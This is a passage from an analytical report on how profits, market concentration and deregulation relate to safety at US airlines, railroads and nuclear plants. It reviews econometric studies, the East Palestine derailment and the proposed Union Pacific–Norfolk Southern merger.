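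Savage's estimate for financial stress matters most to the question of profits and safety, but it is not independent evidence because it relies on Rose's model. Airlines that had recently been in bankruptcy made about 960,000 departures a year, and the average jet airline had 17.7 deaths per million departures. Savage assumed that the troubled airlines' accident rate was 14.8 percent higher than normal, the increase that Rose's model predicts when the operating margin is two standard deviations below average. The extra deaths are 0.96 × 17.7 × 0.148, or about 2.5 a year. This calculation applies Rose's estimate to airlines of every size, although she found little sign of an effect at large ones.

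The estimate for driving comes from a 1991 study by Lance Bylow and Savage. They calculated that deregulation lowered fares by 8.6 percent and increased departures by 6.7 percent, which reduced car travel by 2.2 percent. After allowing for the high death rate on rural roads and for airline passengers being safer drivers than average, they estimated that there were 200 to 300 fewer road deaths each year from 1978 to 1988.

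Other researchers had estimated about 1,700 fewer road deaths a year. Rose considered this implausible because it would mean most of the growth in air travel came from people who would otherwise have driven. But she noted that even a fifth of that number would be more than 300 lives saved a year, which is close to the upper end of Bylow and Savage's range.

Cheaper and more frequent flights saved these lives, not airlines' own safety efforts. Market power in this industry can therefore lead to more deaths even if it makes airlines more careful. When an airline raises fares because it has few rivals, some customers drive instead, and in the late 1980s deaths per passenger-mile were almost 50 times higher in cars than on airlines. This conclusion does not apply to industries whose customers have no riskier alternative.

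### Low profits and accidents in later data

Profits and accidents remained linked after fare control ended. Raghavan and Rhoades (2005) repeated Rose's test on 12 major and 18 regional airlines for 1980 to 2002. According to Savage's summary, higher profits were again associated with fewer accidents across all 30 airlines, a result significant at the 5 percent level. Among the regional airlines, the result was significant only at the 10 percent level. Among the majors, it was in the same direction but could easily have been due to chance.

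This comes closest to replicating Rose's 1990 result. Both samples cover 1980 to 1986, but most of the years in the later sample are new. The difference between large and small airlines remains as uncertain as it was in Rose's accident data.

Financially weak airlines also appear to have more accidents when financial health is measured by bond ratings, which are agencies' opinions of how likely a company is to repay its debts. Stamolampros (2022), in *Economic Pressures on Airlines’ Safety Performance*, reports that Noronha and Singal (2004) used these ratings and reached a conclusion similar to Rose's. Ratings reflect the risk of bankruptcy better than one year's operating margin does, so they more directly test the argument that owners with little left to lose take more risks. Small airlines rarely have rated bonds, so the result probably concerns bigger carriers than those for which Rose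 found the clearest effect.

The Canadian study by Dionne and colleagues fits less well with the idea that airlines are less safe simply because they are short of money. It used quarterly data from 1976 to 1987, before Canada deregulated its airlines, and a broader definition of accidents than Rose's. Airlines whose debts exceeded their assets had worse safety, but among small, solvent airlines, those with more debt relative to equity were safer, possibly because lenders prefer well-run airlines and the loans pay for newer aircraft. For large airlines, neither operating margin nor maintenance spending was significantly related to accidents.

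Pilots' reports also suggest that financial pressure affected safety. In a 1986 survey by the Air Line Pilots Association, a union, 10 percent of pilots said their airline frequently pressured them to fly with more equipment out of order than the rules allowed, and another 40 percent said it sometimes did. Moses and Savage later analyzed the answers and found that pilots at airlines that had lost money in 1980–85 were more likely to say that deregulation had harmed safety, and especially that training and maintenance had become worse. The union had reasons to publicize such complaints, and pilots who fear for their jobs may be more pessimistic about everything. But general pessimism does not easily explain why so many pilots reported pressure to break a specific rule.

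If the pilots were right, the safety of the early 1980s is odd. A recession hurt the whole industry, and Braniff, Continental and Pan American were in serious trouble, yet the large airlines had no passenger deaths in 1980 or 1986. Savage thinks the country may have been lucky. He also suggests that safety is partly a stock that airlines build up in good years by hiring skilled pilots, training them well and buying new aircraft. An airline that stops investing can use up this stock for some time before accidents increase. If so, comparing accidents with the previous year's profits will miss part of the harm, and some failing airlines will have closed or merged before the harm appears.

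Airlines in trouble may let other kinds of quality slip too. In a 1991 model by the economists Maksimovic and Titman, a firm under financial stress raises cash by cutting quality while still charging the old price, because customers take time to notice. Stamolampros cites a study of baggage handling and delays at airlines in distress and in bankruptcy (Phillips and Sertsios, 2013) as support for this model. Safety is easier to cut unnoticed than baggage handling, because passengers quickly discover a lost bag but may never learn that their airline has cut pilot training. However, safety rules and the cost of a crash provide protections that baggage handling lacks.

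#### Fuel prices as a test

Changes in fuel prices provide a better test of cause and effect than an airline's own profits, because no airline controls the price of jet fuel. Stamolampros compared fuel prices with the monthly number of accidents and serious incidents at US airlines from 1990 to 2014, 1,628 events in all. A 10 percent rise in fuel prices was followed three months later by about 8 percent more events. Higher fuel prices also reduced airlines' return on assets.

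A weakness in this evidence is that the result appears only with a three-month delay. When Stamolampros used fuel prices from the same month or the month before, higher prices were associated with fewer events, and prices from two months before showed almost no association. None of these estimates was statistically significant. Airlines may need about three months to adjust their spending, but the result could also be a coincidence.

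Stamolampros notes that expensive fuel also encourages airlines to carry less reserve fuel, which leaves pilots with fewer options if something goes wrong. Even an airline with plenty of cash would then have a reason to cut its reserves, because carrying them would cost more.

Stamolampros used airlines' violations of workplace safety rules to test whether managers' decisions were responsible. Violations per inspection rose after increases in fuel prices and interest rates, and months in which these pressures raised violations also had more accidents. Employees' online ratings of their airlines, a rough measure of morale, showed no such link. But the ratings covered only 80 months, compared with 286 for the violations, so the test was much less likely to detect an effect of morale. The method also assumes that interest rates affect accidents only through the kind of decisions that violations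 measure.

### Airlines close to their profit target

In a 2013 study of 133 US airlines from 1990 to 2007, Peter Madsen, a management professor at Brigham Young University (BYU), found that accidents were most likely when an airline's profit was close to its target. An accident was 7 percent less likely for every 10 percent that profit was above or below the target, according to BYU. The studies above all assume instead that each further rise in profit or fuel prices moves the accident rate in the same direction. Madsen's data included 915 accidents, and he found the same pattern in 5,829 incidents.

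The theory behind this is that people take more risks when a goal is within reach, often without realizing it. If an airline is slightly short of its target, postponing some maintenance or training may be enough to reach it. An airline far above its target doesn't need these savings, and one far below would miss it even with them. Injury rates at firms that just meet earnings forecasts provide a similar test in other industries.

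A straight-line model cannot capture this pattern. Suppose an airline exactly on target has 3 accidents per million departures, and the rate falls by 7 percent for each 10 percent of distance from the target. The rate is then about 2.6 at 20 percent above or below the target and 2.2 at 40 percent. Higher profits would appear to improve safety in a sample of airlines at or above their targets, but to worsen it in a sample at or below them. If the sample is evenly balanced around the target, the line is flat and profits seem not to matter. Madsen believes this is why earlier studies contradicted each other.

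Madsen's result does not necessarily contradict Rose's, because Rose used the level of the operating margin, while Madsen compared each airline's results with its own recent past. An airline that loses 5 percent of its revenue every year has a very low margin, but its results are close to what its managers have come to expect. It could be dangerous both because it lacks money and because a small saving would bring its results up to that level.

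The finding that airlines far below their targets are safer is more surprising, since these airlines should be the shortest of cash. Other changes might explain the finding. An airline whose profits have collapsed may have cut its most difficult routes or retired its oldest aircraft, and inspectors may be watching it more closely. Outsiders also have to infer an airline's target from its past results, and its managers may be aiming for something else.

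Madsen would have regulators focus on airlines that are close to their financial goals, even though these airlines may look healthy, rather than on the smaller, struggling carriers that Rose had in mind.

### Concentration and mergers

Few researchers have tested whether market concentration affects airline safety. Stamolampros did, using a monthly Herfindahl index for domestic flights. When the index rose by 1 percent, there were about 2.8 percent fewer accidents and serious incidents that month. The coefficient is −2.855 with a standard error of 1.520, so the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 6 percent fewer events to very slightly more. The main estimate is significant only at the 10 percent level, but most of the alternative versions in the appendix are significant at the 5 percent level.

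This is weak evidence that a concentrated industry is safer. The model uses monthly changes in the index, so a merger that permanently raised concentration would count almost entirely in the month it happened. An airline could hardly improve its training or replace its aircraft that quickly. Airlines' market shares and the weather also both change with the seasons, and the model has no separate control for the time of year.

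In the doctoral dissertation *Aviation Economics*, Sleiman (2021) also concluded that less competition improves safety. Sleiman examined 850 accidents and incidents at US airlines from 1995 to 2018 and counted how many people on board were hurt or killed. More people were hurt when the industry was less concentrated. Sleiman's explanation is that airlines with fewer rivals earn higher profits and reinvest some of them in safety. But the model contains no data on profits or safety spending. It also measures only how many people are hurt once an accident or incident has happened, so it cannot show whether competition makes accidents more frequent.

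The estimate is also too large to be believable. It implies that a fall of one standard deviation in the Herfindahl index, or 147 points, multiplies the expected number of injuries by about 5.5. If two airlines with 10 percent of the market each merged, the index would rise by 200 points, and the model would predict about 90 percent fewer injuries per accident. This is probably because a few disasters dominate the data. Only 19 of the aircraft were destroyed, but on average about 94 percent of the people aboard them died, while deaths in the other events were extremely rare. Since the model also includes a separate effect for each year, the result depends heavily on the months in which those few crashes happened.

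In both studies the index stayed below 1,400, lower than it would be in a market split equally among seven airlines, so the studies provide no evidence on how a dominant airline would behave. Safety was also improving quickly for other reasons. Sleiman cites an FAA figure that deaths in US commercial aviation fell by 95 percent over two decades, a period that included price wars and a wave of mergers.

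The evidence on how mergers affect punctuality is much better. GAO's *Airline Competition* (2026) reviewed 40 studies of airline mergers. Service generally worsened in the short run on routes where a merger removed a competitor. In one of the strongest studies, a drop from three competitors to two lengthened the average delay by 25 percent and raised the cancellation rate by 7 percent. Delays shortened where a merged airline entered a new route. Some of the harm came from the difficulty of combining workforces and computer systems. In another study, these extra delays faded after about two years in two of three mergers.

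An airline that lets delays grow when it loses a rival does not necessarily neglect safety too. Competition gives an airline a more direct reason to be punctual than to be safe, because passengers can see delays but not crash risk. Savage cites two studies by Rhoades and Waguespack that compared service complaints with safety records. They found no correlation among nine major airlines in 1991–97, but among 21 regional airlines, those with more complaints also had more safety problems. Poor service may therefore be a useful warning sign of safety problems at small airlines, but it is not much use at large ones.

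It is also unclear whether to measure concentration nationally or by route. Eight large US airlines merged into four between 2008 and 2013, which suggests much less competition nationally. But GAO found that the average number of significant competitors on the busiest routes rose from 4.0 in 2007 to 4.6 in 2024, because ultra-low-cost airlines had entered them. On the least busy routes, the number fell from 3.4 to 2.9. An airline sets prices route by route, but it mostly chooses one level of training and maintenance for its whole network. The pressure that matters for safety is therefore probably the pressure on the whole company, which an average across routes may miss.

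That pressure is now greatest at the low-cost airlines. GAO reports that higher costs since the pandemic have hit them particularly hard, while the largest airlines earn more and more from credit cards. If Rose's result still holds, the smaller low-cost airlines deserve the most attention from safety inspectors, although several of them are far bigger than the small carriers in her sample.

### The market penalty for a crash

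Competition could improve safety if customers and investors punished airlines for crashes. Severin Borenstein and Martin Zimmerman's 1988 study, which Rose reviews, covered 74 fatal accidents from 1962 to 1985. In the 62 with passengers on board, the airline's share price fell an average of 1.3 percent on the first trading day and 1.5 percent over two days. That was a loss of about $12 million in 1990 dollars.

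Crashes had little effect on demand for the airline's flights. Before deregulation there was almost no effect. After deregulation, the airline lost 10 to 15 percent of one month's demand, mostly in the first two months after a crash. This fits the idea that a crash hurts a firm more when its customers can easily switch. But the later estimate comes from only 13 accidents and is barely statistically significant at best. It also implies an average revenue loss of more than $100 million, far more than the fall in the airline's stock market value, and Borenstein and Zimmerman could not explain the gap.

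Higher insurance premiums are part of the financial penalty for a crash. Mark Mitchell and Michael Maloney studied 34 crashes that involved pilot error and found that the airlines' shares lost about 2.3 percent of their value, or $31 million, over two days. Premium increases over the next five years cost the airlines about $10 million. As long as insurers charge more to airlines that were at fault, airlines have a reason to be careful even if passengers quickly forget a crash.

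Rose warns that a small penalty after a crash is hard to interpret. Passengers expect an occasional accident even at a careful airline, so they may learn little from one crash. They might still abandon an airline that became clearly more dangerous, and fear of this could be what keeps airlines careful. Alternatively, the penalty may be small because passengers don't pay attention to safety records.

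Rivals do not seem to gain much either. After the eight deadliest accidents, which each killed at least 100 people, demand for other airlines may have risen by about 1 percent for a month, but their share prices did not change. Across all the accidents since deregulation, demand for other airlines fell very slightly, if it changed at all. Some passengers apparently decided not to fly, although Rose doubted that this was true of most who avoided the airline that had the accident.

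## Profits, mergers and accidents on US railroads

US railroads were freed to set prices at about the same time as airlines, but were in a much worse position. The railroads' share of the country's freight fell from more than 60 percent after the Second World War to 37 percent by 1975, because trucks on the new interstate highways had taken much of the best business. *Safety in Numbers?*, by Shashoua, Sridhar and Mittal, describes how regulation stopped railroads from negotiating rates, signing contracts with shippers or closing routes that lost money. Penn Central went bankrupt in 1970, then the largest corporate bankruptcy in US history. In 1976 the government created a company, Conrail, to keep trains running in the Northeast.

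The Staggers Rail Act of 1980 let railroads set their own rates wherever shippers had a real alternative, such as trucks, barges or another railroad. It also let them sign private contracts and abandon unprofitable lines. Safety rules stayed in force. Over the next decades the big railroads merged until four dominated the industry: Norfolk Southern and CSX in the East, and BNSF and Union Pacific in the West. A company shipping freight over a long distance often has only one or two railroads to choose from. The four became very profitable. In 2022, Union Pacific reported an operating margin of about 40 percent and Norfolk Southern about 38 percent.

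### Poor railroads before 1980

Devra Golbe found no clear link between profits and safety in her study of airlines, but she did find one for railroads. In a 1983 article on the years before deregulation, she reported that profitable railroads had fewer accidents than unprofitable ones. According to Shashoua and colleagues, Ian Savage's 1998 book on railroad safety also attributed a rise in accidents in the 1960s to the industry's declining finances.

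Railroads have to pay for their own track, which might explain the contrast with airlines. A railroad can save a lot of money by putting off replacing worn rails and rotten ties for years, but the track then gets steadily worse and trains derail.

Golbe's result does not establish causation. A railroad in a declining industrial region could have low profits and old, badly laid-out lines without one causing the other. The result is also evidence about cash rather than market power, because the government controlled rates.

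Injuries to railroad employees became more common before deregulation, partly because railroads shifted from passenger trains to more dangerous freight work, and then much less common as the companies' finances recovered. Trucking companies and airlines also gained freedom over prices around 1980, but their employees' injury rates barely changed. If deregulation itself had made work safer, injury rates should have fallen in those industries too. The railroads' recovery from near-bankruptcy explains the decline better, and it fits the financing mechanism, under which extra cash helps firms that are short of it.

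### Why accidents fell after 1980

The train accident rate fell early and by a large amount. The rates below are the number of accidents divided by the miles that railroads ran, using figures from Shashoua and colleagues for selected years. Class I railroads are the largest by revenue.

| Year | Class I railroads | Accidents | Accidents per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1980 | 41 | 10,234 | 14.9 |
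| 1990 | 18 | 3,551 | 6.2 |
| 2000 | 9 | 3,591 | 5.2 |
| 2010 | 9 | 2,449 | 3.7 |
| 2015 | 8 | 2,407 | 3.5 |

The number of Class I railroads halved in the 1990s, partly because regulators raised the revenue threshold for the class, yet the number of accidents did not fall. This timing does not fit a simple account in which mergers made railroads safer. It also does not suggest that railroads needed very high profits to improve safety. Shashoua and colleagues cite an estimate that railroads' margins over cost averaged only 5.6 percent in the period after deregulation. This measure differs from operating margin, but it suggests that most of the safety improvement came while railroads were still recovering financially, before they became highly profitable.

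New investment is probably an important part of the explanation. In a study summarized by the Mercatus Center, Jerry Ellig and Patrick McLaughlin attribute the vast majority of the safety gain since 1978 to economic deregulation, which restored railroads' normal incentives to maintain track and equipment. They conclude that safety regulation also helped, but mostly before 1980. The center, where both worked, generally favors deregulation. A larger problem is that the Staggers Act applied to every railroad at once, so nobody can compare deregulated railroads with similar ones that stayed regulated.

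Railroads also lowered their average accident rate by getting rid of track. They abandoned the lines that earned least, which had probably received the least maintenance. Closing these lines would lower the rate even if the remaining track became no safer. Many other lines went to small local railroads, which by 2015 accounted for about 19 percent of the mileage and 19 percent of the accidents. Small railroads therefore had about the same accident rate as large ones, which is a reason to doubt that size alone made much difference.

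Reporting rules are a third possible explanation. The Federal Railroad Administration (FRA), the industry's safety regulator, counts a train accident only if the damage to track, equipment and structures exceeds a threshold, which was $10,500 in 2014. Before 1975 the threshold had stayed at $750 for many years, so inflation pushed more minor accidents over it and exaggerated the rise in reported accidents in the 1960s and early 1970s. Since then the FRA has adjusted the threshold for rising costs. Raising it slightly too much would remove some accidents from the count, but could hardly explain a 65 percent fall in ten years.

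### Does concentration reduce accidents?

Shashoua and colleagues tested the effect of market concentration directly. They treated each state and the District of Columbia as a separate market and tracked them quarterly from 1975 to 2016. Their data include nearly 200,000 accidents, two-thirds of them derailments. They measured concentration with a Herfindahl-Hirschman index that runs from 0 to 100, so their average of 48 equals 4,800 on the usual scale.

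Their full model is

y = a + s + r + αH + βX,

where y is the number of accidents in a state in one quarter and H is the concentration index. X includes train mileage, the number of railroads, unemployment and the size of the labor force. The terms a and s are fixed effects for states and seasons, and r removes anything that affected a whole group of neighboring states in a given year, such as a hurricane or a new technology. What remains is a comparison between neighbors: if concentration rose more in one state than in those around it, did its accidents fall more too?

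Higher railroad concentration went with fewer accidents. The estimated coefficient on concentration, α, is −0.0546, with a standard error of 0.0248. A rise of 20 points in the concentration index, or 2,000 on the usual scale, went with about one fewer accident per state per quarter. At the average values for 2016, a 1 percent rise in concentration went with about 0.4 percent fewer accidents. The researchers call the design quasi-experimental, meaning that it tries to imitate an experiment with ordinary data. But no outside event raised concentration in some states and not in others, so the result depends on the controls removing every other cause. Without any controls, the estimate is more than five times as large.

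The 0.4 percent figure also depends on the choice of year. The model assumes that a given rise in concentration prevents the same *number* of accidents in any year, which is a larger percentage in 2016 than in 1975 because accidents had become much rarer. At the averages for the whole period, the same coefficient implies only about 0.14 percent fewer accidents.

That assumption could produce a link where none exists. Suppose accidents fall by 80 percent everywhere. A busy state goes from 200 a quarter to 40, while its quiet neighbor goes from 10 to 2. The model subtracts the same number from both, so the busy state appears to have improved far more than its neighbor, although both improved at the same rate. Busy states also started with more railroads, and so had more room for mergers. The model could then attribute a fall in accidents to concentration when the two were unrelated. When the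 researchers used only the years since 1990, after the steepest fall, the coefficient shrank to −0.0216 but remained statistically significant. This problem may therefore explain much of the original estimate, but not all of it.

Concentration was also hard to measure. The researchers didn't know how much of each railroad's mileage was in each state, so they divided its total evenly among the states where it operated. A railroad with a huge network in Texas and one short line into Louisiana would count as equally large in both. When they divided mileage by the size of each state's labor force, or used employee hours instead of mileage, the estimates fell to about −0.04 and were significant only at the 10 percent level.

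When the small railroads are excluded, leaving only Class I railroads, the coefficient on concentration changes sign to 0.162, so higher concentration goes with more accidents. Shashoua and colleagues respond that this version also includes the number of Class I railroads, which overlaps heavily with concentration, and that each additional one went with 6.8 more accidents per quarter. This is a fair point, because if a merger removed one Class I railroad and raised the concentration index by 20 points, the model would predict 6.8 fewer accidents from the first change and 3.2 more from the second, a net fall of about 3.5. Still, a finding whose sign depends on which railroads are in the data is a weak basis for policy. Concentration also had no significant relationship with fatal accidents, although these are so rare that the test could easily have missed a relationship.

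#### Where the gain might come from

The researchers proposed that concentration reduces accidents through capital spending, employee hours and less switching, the work of sorting railcars and moving them between trains. They estimated that the link between concentration and accidents shrank by 67 percent when they accounted for capital spending, by 78 percent when they accounted for employee hours and by 68 percent when they accounted for switching.

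These shares add up to more than 200 percent because the researchers tested each explanation separately and the three overlap. The tests also did not control for time. Between 1978 and 2015 railroads merged, employed fewer people, did less switching and had fewer accidents, so any of these trends would seem to explain part of any other. The link between concentration and accidents is about three times as large in these tests as in the researchers' yearly model with time controls.

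Shashoua and colleagues suggest that concentrated railroads charged more and invested the money in safety. In their data, revenue for carrying a ton of freight one mile tripled between 1980 and 2015. But consumer prices nearly tripled too, so unless the figures are already adjusted for inflation, railroads were hardly charging more in real terms. The money for investment more likely came from lower costs. The researchers think that fewer employee hours saved money, which let railroads concentrate on their main business, but new equipment could have reduced both the need for workers and the number of accidents.

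Less switching is the most plausible explanation for the safety gain after mergers. When a shipment passes from one railroad to another, crews have to uncouple the cars, sort them and attach them to another train, and each step risks a collision or an injury. Six railroad workers died in switching accidents between 2009 and 2013. Merging the two railroads removes some of this work, even if the new company spends no more on safety. The gain comes from joining two networks end to end and would be just as large if the merged railroad had strong rivals on every route, so it does not show that a company with few rivals chooses to be more careful.

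The researchers calculate that a railroad monopoly would have about 1,000 fewer accidents a year than a perfectly competitive industry, although their data contain nothing like a national monopoly. At their average of $170,000 per accident, that would save about $170 million a year in damage to track and equipment, or less than 0.3 percent of the industry's $60 billion in revenue. This estimate leaves out chemical cleanups and harm to people, which can cost far more.

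### Longer trains and fewer workers

The big railroads cut staff and equipment despite high profits. Most of them adopted precision scheduled railroading between 2017 and 2019. Under this system, a railroad runs trains on tighter schedules, uses fewer locomotives and yards, and combines cars into longer trains that need fewer crews. Railroad employment has fallen from about 500,000 in the early 1980s to fewer than 200,000 recently. Precision scheduled railroading accounts for only part of this decline, which began decades before most of the big railroads adopted it.

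Long trains are harder to control because the front can be braking downhill while the back is still climbing, and the forces between the cars can push or pull some off the track. Stephens (2025), in *Engineer and trackworker unions to oppose UP-NS merger*, reports that a 2024 National Academies of Sciences study found a higher risk of derailment in long trains that carry mixed freight. Accidents related to how railroads assemble and handle trains had increased sharply since precision scheduled railroading began.

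Replacing two short trains with one long one reduces total derailments unless the long train is more than twice as dangerous. The Academies found that the number of these accidents rose, so having fewer trains did not make up for the greater risk. Union Pacific says its crews now use its own software to arrange cars and locomotives safely, and its head of operations said in 2025 that mainline derailments connected with train handling had fallen to "nearly zero" over four years. If that is right, the danger comes more from badly assembled trains than from length itself, and a railroad can fix it by spending money on the problem.

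The railroads could have paid for more staff, but they made these cuts to raise their margins further, and investors rewarded them for it. A secure and profitable firm may therefore not spend its spare money on safety, because shareholders can demand that money for themselves even when customers have no other supplier.

### The East Palestine derailment

On February 3, 2023, 38 cars of a Norfolk Southern train derailed in East Palestine, Ohio. Some carried hazardous chemicals, and about 2,000 residents had to leave their homes. Three days later, crews released and burned vinyl chloride from five tank cars because the railroad and its contractors feared an explosion. The fire sent black smoke over the town.

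The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents independently of the regulators, concluded that a wheel bearing had overheated and failed, causing an axle to separate. It also found that the burn had been unnecessary, according to Trains' *NTSB releases final East Palestine report*. The NTSB's *Failed Wheel Bearing Caused Norfolk Southern Train Derailment in East Palestine, Ohio* lists safety issues including trackside detectors that did not identify the hot bearing in time, poor training for volunteer firefighters and the continued use of an older type of tank car for hazardous materials.

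The Federal Railroad Administration (2024) investigated separately and came closer to blaming a lack of staff. Besides the bearing, it pointed to Norfolk Southern's procedures and "inadequate staffing" for communicating information. Neither agency named precision scheduled railroading, the length of the train or a drive for profit as the cause. The derailment is therefore evidence that a very profitable railroad can have serious weaknesses, but not that cost-cutting made this bearing fail.

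Two federal reviews provide better evidence of a wider problem at Norfolk Southern. In March 2023 the NTSB opened a special investigation into the railroad's safety culture, after sending teams to five significant accidents there since December 2021 (NTSB, 2023). The FRA did its own safety assessment and found that the railroad had not responded fully to earlier recommendations, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution. Five accidents at one large railroad could be partly bad luck, but the incomplete response to recommendations was a management failure.

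After the derailment, Norfolk Southern installed 187 more hot-bearing detectors and 17 acoustic detectors that pick up the sound of failing bearings, the newspaper reported. The company was profitable enough to have afforded them earlier, but the pressure from regulators, politicians and the public had since changed, as had its own view of the risk.

*The Railway Safety Act Targets the Wrong Margin*, an essay on a proposed federal law, argues that the cost of complying with new rules may leave railroads less money for detectors, track and better maintenance technology. This is a serious concern for a small railroad with a fixed budget, but it is less convincing for one with an operating margin near 40 percent, which could pay for both compliance and these investments.

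### The proposed Union Pacific and Norfolk Southern merger

Union Pacific now wants to buy Norfolk Southern for $85 billion. The deal would create the first railroad to cross the whole country, with about 50,000 miles of track (Trimble 2026, *Union Pacific CEO makes case for $85B Norfolk Southern merger amid pushback*). The Surface Transportation Board, which regulates the industry's rates and mergers, will decide whether to allow it. The board considers the public interest as well as competition (Baratta 2026, *Regulators Finally Poised to Review America’s Biggest Rail Merger*).

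The Surface Transportation Board rejected Union Pacific and Norfolk Southern's first merger application as incomplete in January 2026, accepted a revised one in May and then paused the review until the companies supplied more information. It resumed the review in August without ruling on the merits (Surface Transportation Board, *STB Adopts Procedural Schedule for Consideration of UP-NS Merger*, 2026). Opponents and supporters filed comments by November 18, and replies are due in February 2027. The Board will then hold a public hearing, and its final decision will come in the second half of 2027 at the earliest, according to Railfan & Railroad's *STB Sets Timeline For Merger Review*.

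The companies mainly argue that a single railroad would remove handovers at crowded places such as Chicago, which they expect to reduce delays and costs. Fewer handovers should also mean less switching, the most credible source of safety gains in the concentration study. Union Pacific says it would bring its train-assembly software to Norfolk Southern's network. Its chief executive, Jim Vena, said in November 2025 that the company would have the lowest rate of personal injuries in the country that year and had cut its train accident rate by more than 20 percent. He conceded that it would not lead the industry on train accidents.

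The unions for locomotive engineers and track workers, which represent 53 percent of craft workers at Union Pacific and Norfolk Southern, oppose the companies' merger. They say Norfolk Southern has improved since the East Palestine derailment and has been testing a federal program that lets workers report near misses confidentially, while Union Pacific has offered the program only "lip service". They also object to Union Pacific's long trains and warn that combining the two companies' working cultures is itself a risk. The signal workers' union fears that fewer skilled people will have to cover larger areas, according to Trains' *Signalmen’s union becomes latest to oppose UP-NS merger*.

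Both sides have reasons besides safety for their positions. The rail union SMART opposed the deal when the companies announced it in July 2025, partly on safety grounds (Lassen, 2025, *Two unions announce opposition to UP-NS merger (revised)*). Its transportation division supported the merger after Union Pacific promised the division's members jobs for life. Safety concerns can be sincere and still serve as a bargaining tool, so the companies' accident records and operating plans are more useful than endorsements for judging the merger's safety.

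The National League of Cities found that the operating plan lists one train at 14,533 feet, while the environmental documents give a maximum of 7,785 feet for the same stretch of line, according to Mathews (2026), in *Ya Gotta Read All The Comments*. Long trains can block road crossings in towns along the route and delay ambulances. Mathews's group, the Rail Passengers Association, has asked the Board to reject the deal as proposed.

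Customers are more worried about prices. *Union Pacific Tried to Conceal ‘Offhand’ Remarks Threatening Shippers* (Baratta, 2026) describes a video in which Vena talked about raising rates for customers who had opposed the merger by "3 or 4 extra percent to teach you a lesson". Union Pacific tried to keep the video from the public and dismissed the remark as offhand. A 3 percent increase across the whole industry would cost shippers about $1.8 billion a year, roughly ten times the damage that Shashoua and colleagues think a complete monopoly would prevent.

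Their study is a poor guide to this merger. Union Pacific operates in the West and Norfolk Southern mainly in the East, so in most states the merger would not remove a competitor. It would mostly test whether fewer handovers make railroads safer. The engineers' union also expects the merged railroad to carry heavy debt, which could put a very profitable company under financial pressure. In a bad year, interest payments would leave less cash for maintenance.

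## US nuclear plants before and after price deregulation

Price deregulation covered every US airline and railroad, so researchers had no similar regulated firms to compare them with. Electricity offers a better test because only some states deregulated their markets, and about half of the country's nuclear reactors kept the old pricing system.

Until the late 1990s, traditional utilities owned every US power reactor. Each utility had the exclusive right to sell electricity in its area, and state commissions set its rates high enough to cover its operating costs and pay a return on its investments, a system often called cost-plus pricing. Then several states created competitive wholesale markets and pressed utilities to sell their power plants. *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency* (Davis and Wolfram, 2012) reports that independent companies that sell power in these markets bought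 48 of the 103 reactors, 36 between 1999 and 2002 and 12 between 2004 and 2007. Safety rules stayed in force, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal safety regulator, continued to oversee every reactor.

### Why critics expected safety to fall

A utility under cost-plus pricing can add the cost of a new pump or a larger maintenance crew to its customers' bills. A company that sells at the market price can't, because its spending on safety doesn't change that price. At least until something breaks, each dollar it cuts from maintenance or training adds a dollar to its profit.

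Bier and colleagues (2001), in the NRC's *Effects of Deregulation on Safety*, looked for likely problems in the histories of US airlines, US railroads and British nuclear power. After Britain privatized its nuclear plants, their owners cut staff heavily and relied more on contractors. Safety regulators worried that the plants were losing the people who understood them, and began requiring advance approval for major reorganizations. But competition also made plant managers pay more attention to reliable equipment and to following the rules. The staff cuts might have been worse without the large subsidies that protected the industry's finances in the first years.

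The NRC also warned in its *Fact Sheet on Effects of Electric Utility Deregulation* (2004) that competition could leave some companies less able to pay for safe operation or for dismantling their plants after closure. Owners whose rates were no longer regulated had to meet additional financial standards.

Some of the expected cuts happened. At six sold plants that Davis and Wolfram could follow from the late 1990s to 2002, employment fell by 18 percent, compared with about 6.5 percent at 24 plants that utilities kept. Six plants are too few to establish a pattern, and having fewer workers does not necessarily make a plant less safe.

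### Hausman's comparison of sold and unsold reactors

Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, used a difference-in-differences design to compare the change in safety at the sold reactors with the change at the reactors that utilities kept. Improvements that reached every reactor, such as better equipment, therefore do not count as an effect of the sales. The analysis also accounted for differences in reactor size and technology.

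Hausman used four measures of safety:

- initiating events, which are unplanned changes in a reactor's power that indicate a malfunction
- fires
- escalated enforcement, the NRC's response to more serious violations
- the radiation exposure of workers

The sold plants improved on all four measures. Hausman concludes in the paper's abstract that safety improved after the sales. She is more cautious in an article for a London School of Economics blog, where she writes that the sold plants' record was "if anything" better. She calls the estimates noisy because unsafe events are infrequent, although the results held up in several versions of the analysis.

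The average US reactor had 0.73 automatic emergency shutdowns a year in 1999–2009, so 48 reactors would have about 35 a year. Chance alone would often move that total by roughly six (about 17 percent) or more in either direction. A real improvement of 10 percent would therefore take many years to detect.

Some of the measures are also ambiguous. Workers get much of their radiation dose during refueling and repairs, so shorter outages could reduce exposure even if nobody became more careful. Enforcement depends on what inspectors look for. Most of the sold reactors were in the Northeast and Midwest, while two-thirds of the others were in the South. The study design removes the effect of lasting differences between the groups, but not the effect of a change in only one region, such as a switch to stricter inspectors.

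### More output from the same reactors

The effect on output is much clearer. Davis and Wolfram used 40 years of monthly data to measure each reactor's output as a percentage of the most it was designed to produce. Their model is

Y = βS + cX + r + m,

where Y is a reactor's output in a given month, S is 1 if a utility has already sold the reactor and 0 otherwise, and X represents the reactor's age. The terms r and m are fixed effects for reactors and months. The estimate of β is about 10 percentage points. Without the reactor fixed effects it is only 6.5, because the sold reactors had performed worse than the others for years before their sale.

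The gain in output came mostly from shorter outages and was worth about $2.5 billion a year. Because the extra electricity replaced power from coal and gas, it also prevented about 35 million tons of carbon dioxide emissions a year. A replication with more years of data, *Electricity Market Deregulation* (2019), confirmed that output rose after the plants were sold.

The sales also concentrated reactor ownership in fewer companies, and the three largest came to control about a third of US nuclear capacity. Davis and Wolfram found that this consolidation, which could improve performance by giving owners more experience, explained very little of the gain.

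Higher output could have made accidents more likely, since a reactor that runs for more hours has more chances to malfunction. In a 2011 draft of their paper, Davis and Wolfram found that the number of automatic shutdowns fell at the sold reactors. A difference that large would arise by chance about 9 percent of the time, so it misses the usual 5 percent threshold for statistical significance, but the estimate was precise enough to rule out an increase of more than about 5 percent. Even if the number of shutdowns stayed the same, a reactor that went from running 82 percent of the time to 92 percent would have about 11 percent fewer shutdowns per hour of operation.

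### What a day's outage costs

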